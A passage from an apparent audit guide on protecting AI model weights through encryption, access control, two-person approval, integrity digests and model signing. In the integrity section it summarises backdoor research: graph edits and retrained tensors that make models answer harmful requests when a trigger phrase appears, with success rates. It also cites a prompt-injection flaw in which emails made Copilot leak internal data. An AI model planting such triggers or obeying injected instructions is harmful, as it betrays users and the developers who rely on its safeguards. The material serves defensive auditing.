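3. The key-management service checks its policy to see whether the serving system's account may use the master key.
4. If the policy allows it, the key-management service decrypts the data key and returns it.
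5. The storage service decrypts the file and delivers the weights.

In AWS's system, the master key never leaves a hardware security module (a tamper-resistant device) unencrypted, so an administrator can't copy it to a laptop. Anyone who wants to use the key has to call the key service, which can record who used a customer's key, on which resource and when.

The data key is less well protected than the master key, because AWS allows a company to export it for use in a local application. Someone who keeps a data key and the encrypted file can open that file later without calling the key service again, even if the company has since withdrawn their permission. This is a good reason to let very few accounts use the master key. RAND observed in 2024 that most uses of weights do not require free read access to all of them, so a company should be able to explain a long list of permitted accounts.

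Some forms of encryption also detect changes. AWS's key service uses one called AES-GCM, which calculates an authentication tag from the encrypted data. If someone alters the data, the tag no longer matches. This reveals tampering by an outsider without access to the key, but an engineer who is allowed to use the key can encrypt an altered file and get a valid tag.

### What disk encryption leaves open

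Disk encryption protects the weights only if someone removes the disk or steals the machine while it is off or locked. The machine unlocks the disk when it starts, and from then on the operating system decrypts data for every user and program with permission to read it. A logged-in engineer with read permission can therefore copy the weights as if the disk were not encrypted.

| What someone tries | Disk encryption | Key-management service with its own policy |
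|---|---|---|
| Taking a disk from the data centre | Stops it | Stops it |
| Downloading the files as a storage administrator | Does not stop it | Stops it if the administrator may not use the master key |
| Logging in to a serving machine and copying the files | Does not stop it | Does not stop it if the machine keeps decrypted files |
| Taking over the serving software | Does not stop it | Does not stop it, because that software may use the key |

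All 17 copies of the insurer's weights could be described as encrypted, but they are protected in different ways. The nine copies in training and registry storage are encrypted through the key-management service. The three serving machines fetch the files through that service but save them decrypted on their own disks, so those copies have only disk encryption. The two snapshots and the workstation copy also have only disk encryption. The two backups rely on the backup software's own key. An auditor who tested only the registry would check the encryption of just two copies.

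### Testing the storage settings

The auditor should personally export the storage and key settings, using a read-only account, and record the command and time with the result. A screenshot from an engineer may show the wrong account, or a setting the engineer corrected that morning. The export should cover every storage account listed on the invoices, with its encryption method, its master key and the accounts allowed to use or change that key.

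In many storage services, a default encryption setting applies only to files saved after someone switched it on. Older checkpoints may still be unencrypted, so the auditor has to check the individual files as well as the setting.

An export shows the settings at one moment. Encryption that was on at 10:15 on 14 October could have been off for three weeks in June. A history of changes to the settings can fill this gap if the company was already recording them in June. The settings also can't show what happens to the weights after the serving system decrypts them into memory, where they need a different kind of protection.

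An attempted read is stronger evidence than an export, because permissions from several places can combine in ways that are hard to predict on paper. The auditor puts a dummy file in the same storage, with the same permissions and master key as the weights, and tries to read it from four test accounts:

| Permission to read storage | Permission to use the key | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Refused |
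| Yes | No | Refused |
| No | Yes | Refused |
| Yes | Yes | File opens |

The account with both permissions is there to check the test itself. If the auditor mistypes the file's name, all four attempts will fail, and without that account the three refusals would look like a success. A pass shows that the system refused the right accounts on that day, but the auditor still has to work out separately who else holds both permissions.

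The auditor should also try to fetch the dummy file from outside the company's network without logging in. Weights can be exposed by a setting on the whole storage account or on one file, by a snapshot shared with another cloud account, or by a link that works for anyone who has it. On a model-sharing site such as Hugging Face, one wrong setting can make a private model public. Encryption may not help in these cases. If the storage service manages the key and applies no separate policy, it will decrypt the file for anyone the storage settings let in.

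### Who controls the keys

AWS customers can let one person manage a key and another use it. The Cloud Security Alliance expects a company to separate the roles of model developers, infrastructure administrators and the people who run the key system, so that no single person can easily obtain both the weight files and the key. However, a key administrator who isn't allowed to use a key can often grant herself that permission by editing the key's policy. The auditor should therefore check whether key administrators can also read the stored files.

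The insurer may well have one cloud administrator who controls everything. Hiring a second person only to look after keys would be excessive for a company like this, but requiring a colleague to approve changes to the key policy would add little work.

The alliance has 21 controls for encryption and keys, and it expects an audit of them at least once a year and after any security event. For weights, a good starting point is the key inventory, which should list each key's purpose, owner, status and associated models. The auditor can compare it with the master keys named in the settings export. A key that is in use but missing from the inventory may have no owner to notice its misuse. The alliance also wants each key to have only one purpose, so the key that encrypts the insurer's weights should not also sign its releases.

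To test key rotation, the replacement of keys at set intervals, the auditor compares the dates in the key service with the insurer's schedule. Replacing the master key typically changes how the system encrypts the data keys, but the 28 weight files stay encrypted under the same data keys. Even if rotation is on schedule, someone who exported those data keys can therefore still open the files. To prevent this, the insurer would have to re-encrypt the files with new data keys, which would not protect copies already taken.

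If a key has leaked, the alliance tells the company to use it only to decrypt old data. The auditor can test this by looking for files encrypted with the key after the leak.

### Restoring from backup

The RAND guide by Hodgson and colleagues recommends regular backups of weights and lists model theft among the threats that backups address. The claim about theft is hard to accept, because every backup is another copy that could be stolen. The reason to keep backups is to have the weights available if the originals are lost or damaged, and the auditor should test them for that purpose.

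A backup report marked "completed" shows only that the software wrote something. A timed restore tests whether staff can turn the backup into a working model, and timing should run from the request until the model processes a claim. Suppose the insurer's target is four hours. The backup is intact, and copying 140 GB at 200 MB per second takes about 12 minutes, but the test takes five hours because the only person who can approve the use of the backup key is on a flight.

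The alliance has auditors review checksums for the backed-up files and evidence that restored models perform as well as expected. The insurer could run 200 old claims through the original and the restored model and compare the answers. The restore should cover the whole model artefact, including any adapters.

Management also needs to decide how much recent work it is willing to lose. If backups run nightly, a failure can erase up to a day of work. This hardly matters for a released model, whose weights don't change, but for a model still in training it could mean repeating a day of computing.

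The test should assume that the main site is gone. If the key service there holds the only key to the backup, the insurer won't be able to read the backup. Keeping a spare copy of the key at another site solves this but gives a thief another target, and the alliance expects the company to assess that trade-off. After the test, someone has to delete the restored copy so that the audit doesn't leave an unregistered copy behind.

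### Proving that a retired checkpoint is gone

Several codes make deletion a security duty. The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) has 13 principles, and the law firm Wiggin lists the last as proper disposal of data and models. TechRepublic's *UK Announces 'World-First' Cyber Code of Practice* adds that this duty applies when a company transfers or shares ownership of a model, as the insurer might if it sold its motor business. Developers who sign the EU's Code of Practice must keep security measures in place until the weights are public or securely deleted, according to Zacherl's unofficial online edition. That rule still covers a retired checkpoint that has not been made public or securely deleted.

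The test works better if the auditor picks retired checkpoints from the training-job records and looks for each one, because deletion tickets cover only the checkpoints that somebody remembered to delete. Some storage services keep earlier versions of deleted files, so the search has to include those versions as well as snapshots and backups. If staff delete a checkpoint on 1 March and the backup software keeps files for another 90 days, anyone with access to the backups can recover it until 30 May. After that date, the auditor can ask the backup team to restore it, and the attempt should fail.

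The alliance's standard for disposal is that no forensic method could recover the data. A cloud customer can't inspect the provider's disks, so destroying the master key is often the most practical way to come close to meeting it. Without that key, nobody can decrypt the data keys, so all encrypted copies become unreadable, including those in backups that have not yet expired.

Destroying the key does not affect a decrypted copy or a data key that someone exported earlier, so the insurer's workstation copy would remain usable. If the insurer uses one master key for all its models, destroying it would also make the stored copies of the current model unreadable, so a separate key for each version is worth the small extra effort. Many key services impose a waiting period during which an administrator can cancel the destruction, so the auditor should confirm that the key has been destroyed, not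 just scheduled for destruction.

The eighth checkpoint listed in the insurer's training records is still missing from storage. An engineer may have deleted it while tidying up and not recorded the deletion, or someone may have moved it out of the company. Storage would look the same in either case, so the auditor should report the checkpoint as unaccounted for and ask for the logs showing who last read it.

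## Who and what can read, copy or change the weights

Logs may show who last opened the insurer's missing checkpoint. To find out who else could have taken it, the auditor needs a list of every person and program able to read the weights. The access policy is a poor source for this list because it records who management meant to have access. The auditor needs to establish effective access, which covers everyone and everything that can actually read or change the weights.

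### Deriving effective access from system records

Reading the stored copy takes permission to read the storage and permission to use the key. Two other routes avoid this requirement. An administrator of a serving machine can read the decrypted weights in its memory, and someone who can restore a backup gets a fresh copy. If ∩ means "on both lists" and ∪ means "on at least one list", then:

effective read access = (storage readers ∩ key users) ∪ serving-memory readers ∪ backup restorers

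The auditor exports each list from the system that enforces it and replaces every group with its members, since a single entry for "data science" may stand for 30 people. At the insurer, 23 identities (accounts that a person or program uses) can read the storage and 16 can use the key, but only 11 can do both. Seven administrators can read the serving machines' memory, and three of them are among those 11. Five identities can restore backups, and two of them are already counted. In total, 11 + 4 + 3 = 18 identities have access, but the policy lists 12.

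| Route | Identities added | Named in the policy | Not named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage and key | 11 | 9 | A notebook server's account, an AI coding agent's account |
| Serving memory | 4 | 1 | Two IT administrators, a supplier's support account |
| Backup restore | 3 | 2 | The backup software's account |
| Total | 18 | 12 | 6 |

The auditor has to compare names as well as totals, because if one of the 12 named identities had lost its access, the same totals would mean that seven unapproved identities had access, not six. The six unapproved identities should not necessarily all lose access, since the backup software needs it to work. For each one, management has to correct either the permissions or the policy.

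The formula is complete only if management has dealt with the stray copies. As long as the copy on the engineer's workstation exists, everyone who can log in there belongs on the list. The formula also leaves out administrators who can't read the weights today but could give themselves permission, so the auditor should list them separately.

The auditor needs a separate list of who can change the weights, because an account may be able to overwrite a file without being able to decrypt it. Someone who can edit the registry can also point the serving system at a different version without changing any weight file. The list therefore includes everyone who can write to the registry's storage, edit its entries, or replace files on the serving machines.

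### Programs, suppliers and AI agents

Six of the 18 identities belong to programs: the serving system, the training pipeline, the release pipeline, the notebook server, the coding agent and the backup software. A pipeline is a script that automatically runs a series of steps. Anyone who can edit the release pipeline's script can make it copy the weights somewhere else, even if their own account can't access them. RAND's SL2 addresses this risk by restricting access to both the weights and the code that can reach them. The auditor should add the script's editors to the list unless a second developer has to review every change.

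Notebooks, which data scientists use to run code interactively, raise a similar problem. A shared notebook server may read storage through one account, so everyone who can open a notebook gets that account's permissions, and the storage log shows only the server's name.

Programs prove who they are with stored credentials, which a thief can copy. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study for the British defence think tank RUSI, describes an attack that Google reported in August 2025. The attackers stole tokens that the Drift chatbot used to connect to companies' Salesforce accounts. They used the tokens to take large volumes of customer data and also looked for more credentials, such as AWS access keys. Stronger login checks for employees would probably not have helped, because the tokens worked without anyone logging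 in.

The auditor can't export a list of the cloud provider's staff, so the evidence about their access comes mainly from the provider's independent audit reports and the contract, unless hardware hides the weights from the provider. The supplier's support account is easier to examine. The auditor can ask who knows the password and whether it works when no support case is open.

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with tools. If the insurer's coding agent works under an engineer's login, it can do everything she can, and nobody can tell its actions from hers in the logs. The Cloud Security Alliance expects the identity inventory to separate people, service accounts and AI agents. Its control IAM-18 restricts agents to the tools they need, but the audit steps printed under it deal with consent and user records in training, so an auditor who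 followed them exactly would not test the restriction.

A better test is to give the agent a dummy file with the same permissions as the weights and tell it to copy the file outside the network. Even if the agent declines, a differently worded request might succeed, so the auditor should also run the copy command directly under the agent's account and check that the storage system blocks it. The instruction could also come from someone outside the company. Hurel and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a flaw researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025, in which hidden instructions in an incoming email could make the assistant disclose internal data.

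### Permissions that one person should not combine

"Access to the model" can mean at least five things: being able to query the model (send it claims and receive answers), read its weights, write to them, approve a release, or grant access to others. Querying is the least dangerous, but Hurel and colleagues still rate it a medium risk for model theft, because someone can train an imitation on enough answers. They rate reading the weights a high risk for theft, and they consider write access the riskiest type overall because it allows direct tampering. They describe their ratings, which are based on published research, reported incidents and expert workshops, as indicative.

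Some of these permissions become much more dangerous when one person holds both:

| Combination | What one person could do |
|---|---|
| Write and approve a release | Plant a backdoor and put the altered model into service |
| Read and grant access | Create a second account, copy the weights with it and then delete it |
| Approve a release and grant access | Make an accomplice, or a second account, the other approver |
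| Write and grant access | Give a colleague's unused account write access and tamper under that name |

The permission to grant access is the hardest to contain, because its holder can usually acquire the other four permissions. Companies can't abolish it, but they can require a second person to confirm each grant. To test for forbidden combinations of permissions, the auditor first matches every account to its owner, because an engineer with both an ordinary account and an administrator account may hold half of a forbidden combination in each.

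The Cloud Security Alliance goes further and has auditors check that nobody can access both the raw training data and the production models. The insurer's engineers fine-tune the model on past claims and also debug it, so this rule would split their team of five. It would make a backdoor harder to plant and conceal, but it would be difficult for a small company to follow literally. A reasonable substitute is to let the engineers keep read access to both and have someone outside the team approve each release.

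RAND's table of weight controls, part of the guide by Hodgson and colleagues, can supply the criteria. It has 19 entries, eight of which mainly concern who or what can reach the weights. The table doesn't prescribe tests for them, but an auditor could use these:

| Control | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Encrypt the weights and admit only authorised staff (MW.ACA-1) | Compare effective access with the approved list |
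| Restrict access by role and privilege (MW.ACA-2) | Ask which task requires each permission |
| Restrict network access for storing and transferring weights (MW.NSC-1) | Try to reach the storage from an ordinary office laptop |
| Segment the systems that process weights (MW.NSC-2) | Try to connect to a serving machine from another part of the network |
| Limit entry, with badges, guards and surveillance (MW.PSC-1 and MW.PSC-2) | Compare working badges with the current staff list |
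| Keep weights on secure servers (MW.SSI-1) | Search laptops and workstations for copies |
| Isolate the storage from outside access (MW.SSI-2) | Try to fetch a dummy file from outside the company |

None of these controls limits how many people a company can authorise. A company that authorised all 400 of its staff could pass MW.ACA-1, so the auditor also has to ask whether the approved list is short enough.

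### Two-person authorisation

Under two-person authorisation, nobody can perform a sensitive action without a second person's approval. RAND includes it in SL3, where several people, among them a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, have to approve each full copy of the weights. For the insurer, one approver besides the requester would probably do:

1. An engineer asks to copy the current version to a new serving machine and gives a reason.
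2. The approval system sends the request to the people eligible to approve it, leaving out the engineer.
3. One of them logs in, reads the request and approves it.
4. The system issues a credential that permits this one copy and expires after an hour.

The last step makes the rule binding. If the engineer's everyday account can copy the files anyway, the approval is only a form.

The auditor tries to break the rule with a dummy file and then searches the year's records for signs that anyone else has done so:

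| Weakness | What the auditor tries | What the auditor looks for in the records |
|---|---|---|
| Self-approval | Requesting with one account and approving with another that belongs to the same person | Requests and approvals by the same person under different accounts |
| Approval by a subordinate | Sending a manager's test request to someone who reports to that manager | Pairs of names that match a reporting line at the time |
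| Emergency account | Using the account in a drill and seeing who receives an alert | Uses without a matching incident or a later review |
| Direct action | Copying the file with ordinary storage commands and no request | Copies in the storage log without a matching approval |

Auditors have to start from the storage log to find actions that bypassed the approval system, because the approval system has no record of them. For example, if the storage log lists 43 copies of weight files last year and the approval system lists 40, a sample drawn from the approval system would miss the other three.

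A subordinate's approval is a weak control because it is hard to refuse the boss. In a small team, the only other person who understands the request may well report to the requester. Somebody in IT security could then approve it instead, after asking what the copy is for. Emergency accounts need different treatment because the company keeps them for nights when no approver can be reached. Management can't prevent every misuse of these accounts, but it can have each use trigger an alert, review the use the next working day and change the password afterwards.

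How long approvers take is also worth measuring. If one manager approved 200 requests with a median time of four seconds, the software required approval, but the manager probably didn't review most of the requests carefully.

A pass shows that one person could not act alone by the routes tested. Two people can still collude, and one can deceive the other. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* reproduces RAND's list of ways to reach weights through people, which includes bribes, extortion and placing a candidate in a job. A well-funded attacker could use more than one of these. An AI agent shouldn't count as the second person, especially if it works under the requester's credentials.

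### Joiners, movers and leavers

Access often outlives the reason for it. The auditor can check this by comparing personnel records with the permissions export, and since both are digital, the comparison can cover everyone:

- **Joiners.** Someone with authority approved the access before it began.
- **Movers.** People who changed jobs lost the permissions that only their old job required.
- **Leavers.** Every login, token and key stopped working by the end of the last working day.

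Former staff's access needs the closest check, because disabling a person's login does not always cancel the tokens they created earlier. Someone could copy the insurer's weights in about 19 minutes, so even an afternoon's delay in cancelling them matters. The personnel file may also omit contractors, including the one who set up the test server in March. The auditor can find contractors through purchase orders and supplier invoices.

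In a periodic access review, managers confirm that each person still needs each permission. The Cloud Security Alliance asks for one at least every year and after significant changes. An annual cycle is slow for weights, because an engineer who changed teams just after one review could keep her access for almost a year. Some managers also approve every permission without checking. To test for this, the auditor can, with management's consent, give a test account a permission it plainly doesn't need and see whether the next reviewer removes it. The auditor also exports the permissions again after the review to check that any access managers decided to remove is gone from the system.

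Time-limited access makes security depend less on reviews. If an engineer needs the weights for four hours a month, permission that expires after each session is active for 48 hours a year, or about 0.5% of the time. Someone who steals her credentials at any other time would have to request access and persuade an approver. The limit doesn't stop an engineer from copying the files during an approved session.

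RAND's SL2 requires staff to log in with hardware security keys that use the FIDO standard. The key's response works only for the genuine site's address, so an employee who falls for a fake login page gives the attacker nothing reusable. RAND wants staff to use the key for every sensitive interaction, or again after a short period such as 60 seconds. The auditor should try to log in without the key, both with a text-message code and through the helpdesk's recovery process, since an attacker will choose the weakest method the company still accepts. If both attempts fail, a stolen password is not enough to log in, but this doesn't test whether a token stolen after login would work.

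### Leaks and thefts by people with access

In the best-known leak of weights, Meta distributed its LLaMA language model to approved outside researchers in February 2023, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues, citing a letter from two US senators, attribute the leak to human and technical errors and inadequate protection. Neither vetting the recipients nor revoking their accounts could control what happened to the files after Meta distributed them. The leak would have been much harder if the researchers had worked on Meta's own machines through a restricted interface.

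Another case concerns know-how. In 2025, US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. They alleged that he took information about the hardware and software platform behind the data centres where Google trains its models. Hurel and colleagues cite the indictment but no verdict, so an auditor should look up the outcome before presenting the allegations as fact. Even if they are true, strict control of weight files would not have prevented the theft. RAND points out that know-how can leak through a conversation or a visible screen.

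Suppliers can expose material by accident. Business Insider reported that a contractor working for Anthropic had left a folder open to anyone. The folder contained guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning. The report gave no evidence of malicious use, and Hurel and colleagues do not mention any weights in the folder. An access review at Anthropic would probably not have found the problem, because the faulty setting was in the contractor's storage.

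Hurel and colleagues found no case in which a court ruled that an insider stole model weights. They note that companies disclose few incidents, so the lack of a ruling is weak evidence of how often such thefts happen. The argument for insider controls therefore depends heavily on expert judgement and on experience with other kinds of secrets. The LLaMA leak is the strongest evidence that people with permission to access weights can leak them, and it supports limits on handing over files more directly than it supports background checks or access reviews.

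### Access for outside evaluators

AI developers increasingly let outside organisations test their models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. Hurel and colleagues studied how to do this securely, drawing on 39 experts and three workshops held between October and December 2025. Google supported the project, and its participants included both developers and evaluators. The study covers closed frontier models and uses three levels of access:

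| Level | What the evaluator can do |
|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Send queries and see the answers, with basic documentation |
| AL2, grey-box | Also see some internal values, and fine-tune the model |
| AL3, white-box | Inspect everything, including the weights and training data |

AL2 access allows fine-tuning, which changes the weights. The developer should confine fine-tuning to a separate copy and make sure the evaluator's account can't add that copy to the registry.

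Giving evaluators more access to a model improves the evaluation but increases the security risk. Hurel and colleagues cite researchers who argue that evaluators limited to black-box tests can misidentify why a model behaves as it does. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice commit to giving independent evaluators "sufficient access", but Hurel and colleagues found no agreed definition of the term. An auditor can still compare the access granted with the written purpose of the evaluation. If the insurer hires a consultancy to check whether the model treats similar claims alike, the consultancy should only need to query the model.

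For evaluators who do need the weights, the study recommends recorded sessions, credentials that expire automatically, and environments from which nobody can export files. After the evaluation, the auditor can ask the evaluator to try the old credentials and confirm that they fail. The contract may also require the evaluator to destroy any data received, though a certificate of destruction is only the evaluator's own statement that it did so. The insurer's own auditors need similar limits.

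### How many people should have access

In May 2024, RAND listed reducing the number of people authorised to access model weights as a priority for frontier developers. It said that none of its priority measures was widely implemented but that all were feasible within a year. Some of the experts it interviewed insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number falls to, say, the low tens. Others thought such a deep cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

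Restricting access to the weights makes research harder. At SL3, even authorised users cannot read the weights directly, and RAND concedes that much popular software for debugging and for studying a model's inner workings needs that access. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues likewise expect the higher levels of protection for technical insights to substantially restrict ordinary research practices. Narrow access can also weaken security, because fewer people can notice something odd in the weights and work stops when the only approver is on a flight, as in the insurer's restore test.

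RAND's main proposal is to restrict what people can do with the weights, so that more people can work with them safely. Researchers could use approved functions that run the model without revealing the weights, work in a sealed room, or run any code on a server that limits how much data comes out. At RAND's example limit of 400 KB per hour, stealing a model of several terabytes would take centuries.

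The limit protects the insurer less well. Its 35 GB compressed model would take about ten years to extract at that rate, but a 0.55 GB adapter would take only eight weeks. RAND warns that rate limits may become untenable if much smaller models turn out to be dangerous. The insurer would need to set a lower limit for adapters or forbid their export.

A rough calculation shows how much removing identities lowers the risk of theft. Suppose each identity has a 0.25% chance per year of leading to a theft, through misuse by its owner or through stolen credentials, and that these risks are independent. The chance of at least one theft in a year is then 1 − 0.9975^18, or 4.4%, with 18 identities, and 3.0% with 12. If a theft costs the insurer $3 million, as assumed earlier, each identity adds roughly $7,500 a year to the expected loss.

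The notebook server's access is not worth $7,500 a year, but access for an engineer who debugs the model every week may well be. The insurer should therefore remove the accounts nobody needs before it makes its engineers' work harder. At a frontier developer that stood to lose $1 billion, each identity would cost $2.5 million a year under the same assumptions, and the experts who want the number of identities in the low tens would have a much stronger case. The 0.25% annual risk per identity is a guess, and the risk surely varies between a closely watched service account and an administrator with full control. Even so, asking each team whether its access is worth the cost is more useful than setting one maximum for every company.

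## Checking files with digests, signatures and provenance records

After the insurer removes unneeded accounts, several people and programs can still overwrite its weights. Digests and signatures show whether the files in use are the approved ones.

### From approval to loading

Suppose the insurer's release has 34 files. Besides the 28 weight files, it includes the tokenizer, the configuration, the computation graph, the chat template (which lays out a request as text for the model), the default settings for generating answers, and an index of which weights are in which file. The insurer checks them in six steps:

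1. The release pipeline computes a SHA-256 digest for each file.
2. The pipeline writes a manifest that lists every file's name and digest, along with the model's version number.
3. The approver signs the manifest with a private key.
4. Before a serving machine loads the model, its software checks the signature against a public key it already trusts.
5. The software recomputes the digest of every file in the model's folder.
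6. The software refuses to load the model if a listed file is missing, an unlisted file is present or a digest differs.

The signature check has to come before the comparison because an intruder could have replaced the manifest along with the files. Unlisted files matter because some serving software loads whatever is in the folder. An adapter placed there could change the model's answers while all 34 listed files stayed intact.

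A machine that hashes 2 GB per second would take 70 seconds to check the insurer's 140 GB of weights. Published figures suggest this speed is realistic but not guaranteed. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, estimate that ordinary processors would need 50 to 100 hours to check 10,000 models of 50 GB each, which works out to 1.4 to 2.8 GB per second. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, report check times of up to 26 seconds for GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion weights. At four bytes per weight, that is about 0.25 GB per second, and at that speed the insurer's files would take about nine and a half minutes. The insurer should time the check on its own machines before deciding how often to run it.

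The six steps don't prevent someone from bringing back an old release. If the insurer retired a version in June because of a flaw, that version's files would still match its manifest and its signature would still be valid. The software therefore also has to compare the manifest's version number with the one currently approved in the registry.

### Keeping the reference digests out of reach

Anyone who can overwrite the weights must not be able to access the private signing key, add their own key to the serving machines' list of trusted public keys, or edit the software that checks signatures. The auditor can export the names of everyone who can do each of these things and check whether any of them can also write to the weights.

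If a single administrator has all of these powers, internal audit can keep its own record as a simple safeguard. At each release, the auditor computes the manifest's 64-character digest and stores it where nobody in IT can change it. If someone later alters a weight file and adjusts the manifest to match, the manifest's digest will no longer match the auditor's record.

The auditor should also recompute the file digests without relying on the company's tools. Two hashing programs from different suppliers are enough, and the auditor can first test both on a known input (the SHA-256 digest of "abc" begins with ba7816bf). The auditor should hash the files on the serving machines' disks, because a match in the registry doesn't show what those machines load. An intruder who controls a serving machine could make it return the original data to the hashing program and the altered data to the serving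 software. To make this harder, the auditor can take a snapshot of the disk, hash the files on a separate machine and then delete the snapshot.

A mismatch shows that a file changed, but not why. For example, an engineer may have corrected a configuration setting and skipped the release process because the change seemed trivial. The auditor should keep the altered file and compare it with the approved version before anyone restores that version.

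To test whether the serving system enforces the check, the auditor prepares several copies of the model in a test environment and tries to load each one:

| Copy of the model | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Unaltered current release | Loads |
| One byte changed in a weight file | Refused |
| Tokenizer file removed | Refused |
| Unlisted adapter added | Refused |
| Manifest signed by an employee who may not approve releases | Refused |
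| Complete, correctly signed release from last year | Refused |

A system that logs a warning and loads the model anyway fails the test. The auditor should also look for a setting that turns the check off and read its change history for the year. The model-security domain of the Cloud Security Alliance's matrix has controls for integrity checks, signing, artefact scanning and safe file formats. These tests provide evidence for the integrity-check and signing controls.

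Testing with altered files is worthwhile because a check can look complete in the code without comparing the file with anything. In an abridged code listing by Spoczynski and Melara, the function computes a model's digest and marks the model as verified without comparing the digest with an approved value. It checks signatures only if the user supplies keys. A finished product may well fill these gaps, but an auditor who saw only the "verified" result would not know whether it had.

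### Why a check at download is not enough

Many companies check a model only when they download it, so the check cannot detect later changes to the files. If the insurer verifies its files on 3 March and a serving machine restarts on 20 May, anyone with write access has had 11 weeks to change them. Gan and Ghodsi cite the case of an intern who sabotaged internal models at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and argue that a system should ideally verify a model before each use.

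In a time-of-check to time-of-use attack, someone changes a file after the software has checked it but before the software uses it, so even a short gap between the two can matter. The code listing by Spoczynski and Melara leaves such a gap because it reads the file once to compute the digest and again to load the model. The auditor can ask the developers whether their software loads the same bytes that it hashed. Software that reads the file twice should at least block changes between the two readings.

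Checking at every load is a small burden for the insurer. If each serving machine restarts once a night, the 70-second check adds about seven hours a year to each machine's loading time, and the insurer can restart one machine while the other answers requests. Developers who run thousands of machines, or who start new ones within seconds when demand rises, have more reason to want a faster method.

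Gan and Ghodsi built a system that does the hashing on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large models. Ordinary SHA-256 works through a file in order, so it can't use a GPU's thousands of parallel units well. Their system can instead use a Merkle tree. It splits the model into blocks, hashes the blocks in parallel, then hashes the digests in pairs until one is left. If the insurer's 140 GB were divided into 140,000 blocks of 1 MB, the tree would have about 18 levels above the blocks. If one block changed, the system would need to rehash only that block and about 18 pairs of digests.

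In the tests, the GPU method was up to 269 times faster than a CPU-based method for models and up to 180 times faster for datasets. The insurer wouldn't see such a gain if its disks deliver only 2 GB per second, because reading the files would still take 70 seconds. The main benefit would be checking the weights as they arrive in GPU memory, which leaves less opportunity to change them afterwards.

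Spoczynski and Melara propose a similar system on Intel hardware and claim that it cuts verification of a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds. They also claim that verification takes less than a millisecond per gigabyte, but this can only apply to data already in GPU memory. They give a speed of 32 GB per second for the link between main memory and the GPU, so the transfer alone takes about 31 milliseconds per gigabyte.

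GPU verification that uses a Merkle tree gives a different digest from ordinary SHA-256, so the manifest has to name the method and the auditor needs a tool that supports it. Gan and Ghodsi's system also copies the private key into GPU memory when it signs a model, and a thief could also steal it from there. The insurer signs only a few releases a year, so it can sign more slowly and keep the key in a hardware security module.

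### Checks that cover only part of the model

*ShadowLogic* (Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring, 2025) shows what can go wrong if a company hashes only the weights. The researchers changed how two small language models behaved by editing their computation graphs in ONNX, a common format for exchanging models. They compared a model's internal values on 100 harmless and 100 harmful requests and found a pattern associated with refusing to answer. They then added operations to the graph that counteract this pattern whenever a secret phrase appears in the request, and disguised the test for the phrase as ordinary matrix multiplication.

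With the phrase, the altered Phi-3 model complied with 62% of harmful requests and the altered Llama 3.2 with 70%, while the original models complied with none. Responses took only 1.2% longer, and normal answers looked the same. The learned weights had not changed, so digests of the weights alone would have matched those of the original models.

Large ONNX models usually have their weights in separate data files and their graph in a much smaller file. An auditor who hashes only the large files could miss this attack, but a digest of the graph file would expose it. Schulz and colleagues recommend signing the full graph and comparing deployed graphs with stored ones. The six small files in the insurer's manifest therefore need the same protection as the 28 large ones.

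A company can also leave some of the weights out of its checks. *BADENGRAM* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model with 176 billion weights. The model has a built-in memory that looks up stored values for short sequences of text and feeds them into the calculation. The researchers left the memory's contents unchanged and retrained only six tensors (tables of weights) that control how the retrieved values enter the calculation. These tensors contain 32.8 million weights, or 0.019% of the model.

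The researchers trained one altered version for each of two sets of harmful requests. With the trigger, these versions gave harmful answers to 47.8% and 64.0% of the requests, and without it, to 0.9% and 0%. Both would have passed a check of the memory table, and also a check of the rest of the model that left out the memory component.

Fogel and colleagues also built a verifier that follows the sequence described above, with a signed manifest covering every file. It accepted the original model and rejected the altered one, flagging exactly the six changed tensors. This is good evidence that a complete manifest catches this kind of tampering. The result depends little on the particular attack, because any change to the stored weights would alter a digest. The researchers assumed that the signing process was trustworthy and did not try to defeat the verifier.

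A digest for each file would show which of the insurer's 28 files had changed, but not which part of that 5 GB file. A digest for each tensor would narrow the search to one tensor among several hundred. These digests take little compute and would save investigators time, though they are not needed to block a bad file.

### Model signing in practice

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, publishes a specification for signing models. Some publishers already sign their models. NVIDIA, for example, signs models just before it publishes them in its NGC catalogue. The signing format combines a manifest of file digests, optional details such as the version and training configuration, and one signature over the whole bundle. Anyone can verify the signature with NVIDIA's public certificate and open-source tools.

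The format allows three ways of managing keys, which call for different audit tests:

| Method | Who vouches for the signer | What the auditor checks |
|---|---|---|
| Company certificates | The company's own certificate authority | Who can issue a signing certificate, and whether staff revoke it when an approver leaves |
| Self-signed certificate | Nobody but the signer | Whether the recipient obtained the certificate by a separate, trusted route |
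| Keyless signing with Sigstore | An identity provider and Sigstore's certificate authority | Whether the software accepts only named identities |

Sigstore is an open-source system for signing software. According to Gan and Ghodsi, the signer logs in through an identity provider, and a certificate ties that identity to the signature. Sigstore also records the signature in a transparency log, which others can inspect. This "keyless" signing uses a private key only briefly. The insurer therefore wouldn't have to guard a key for years, but an attacker would target the approver's login instead.

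A common mistake with keyless signing is to accept any valid signature. Almost anyone with an account at a supported provider can produce one, so the insurer's software must require the approver's identity and the expected provider. The auditor can sign a test manifest with an unrelated account and confirm that the serving system rejects it. The insurer can also watch the transparency log for signatures that carry its approvers' names but match no release. If the log is public, outsiders may learn how often the insurer releases models.

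Spoczynski and Melara criticise current signing tools for assuming a single trusted signer, although several organisations may contribute to one model. The insurer's model has at least two contributors, the developer of the base model and the insurer. When the insurer signs the fine-tuned version, it vouches for the whole file, including billions of weights that it didn't train from scratch. It should therefore keep the developer's signed manifest alongside its own.

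### Files that run code when loaded

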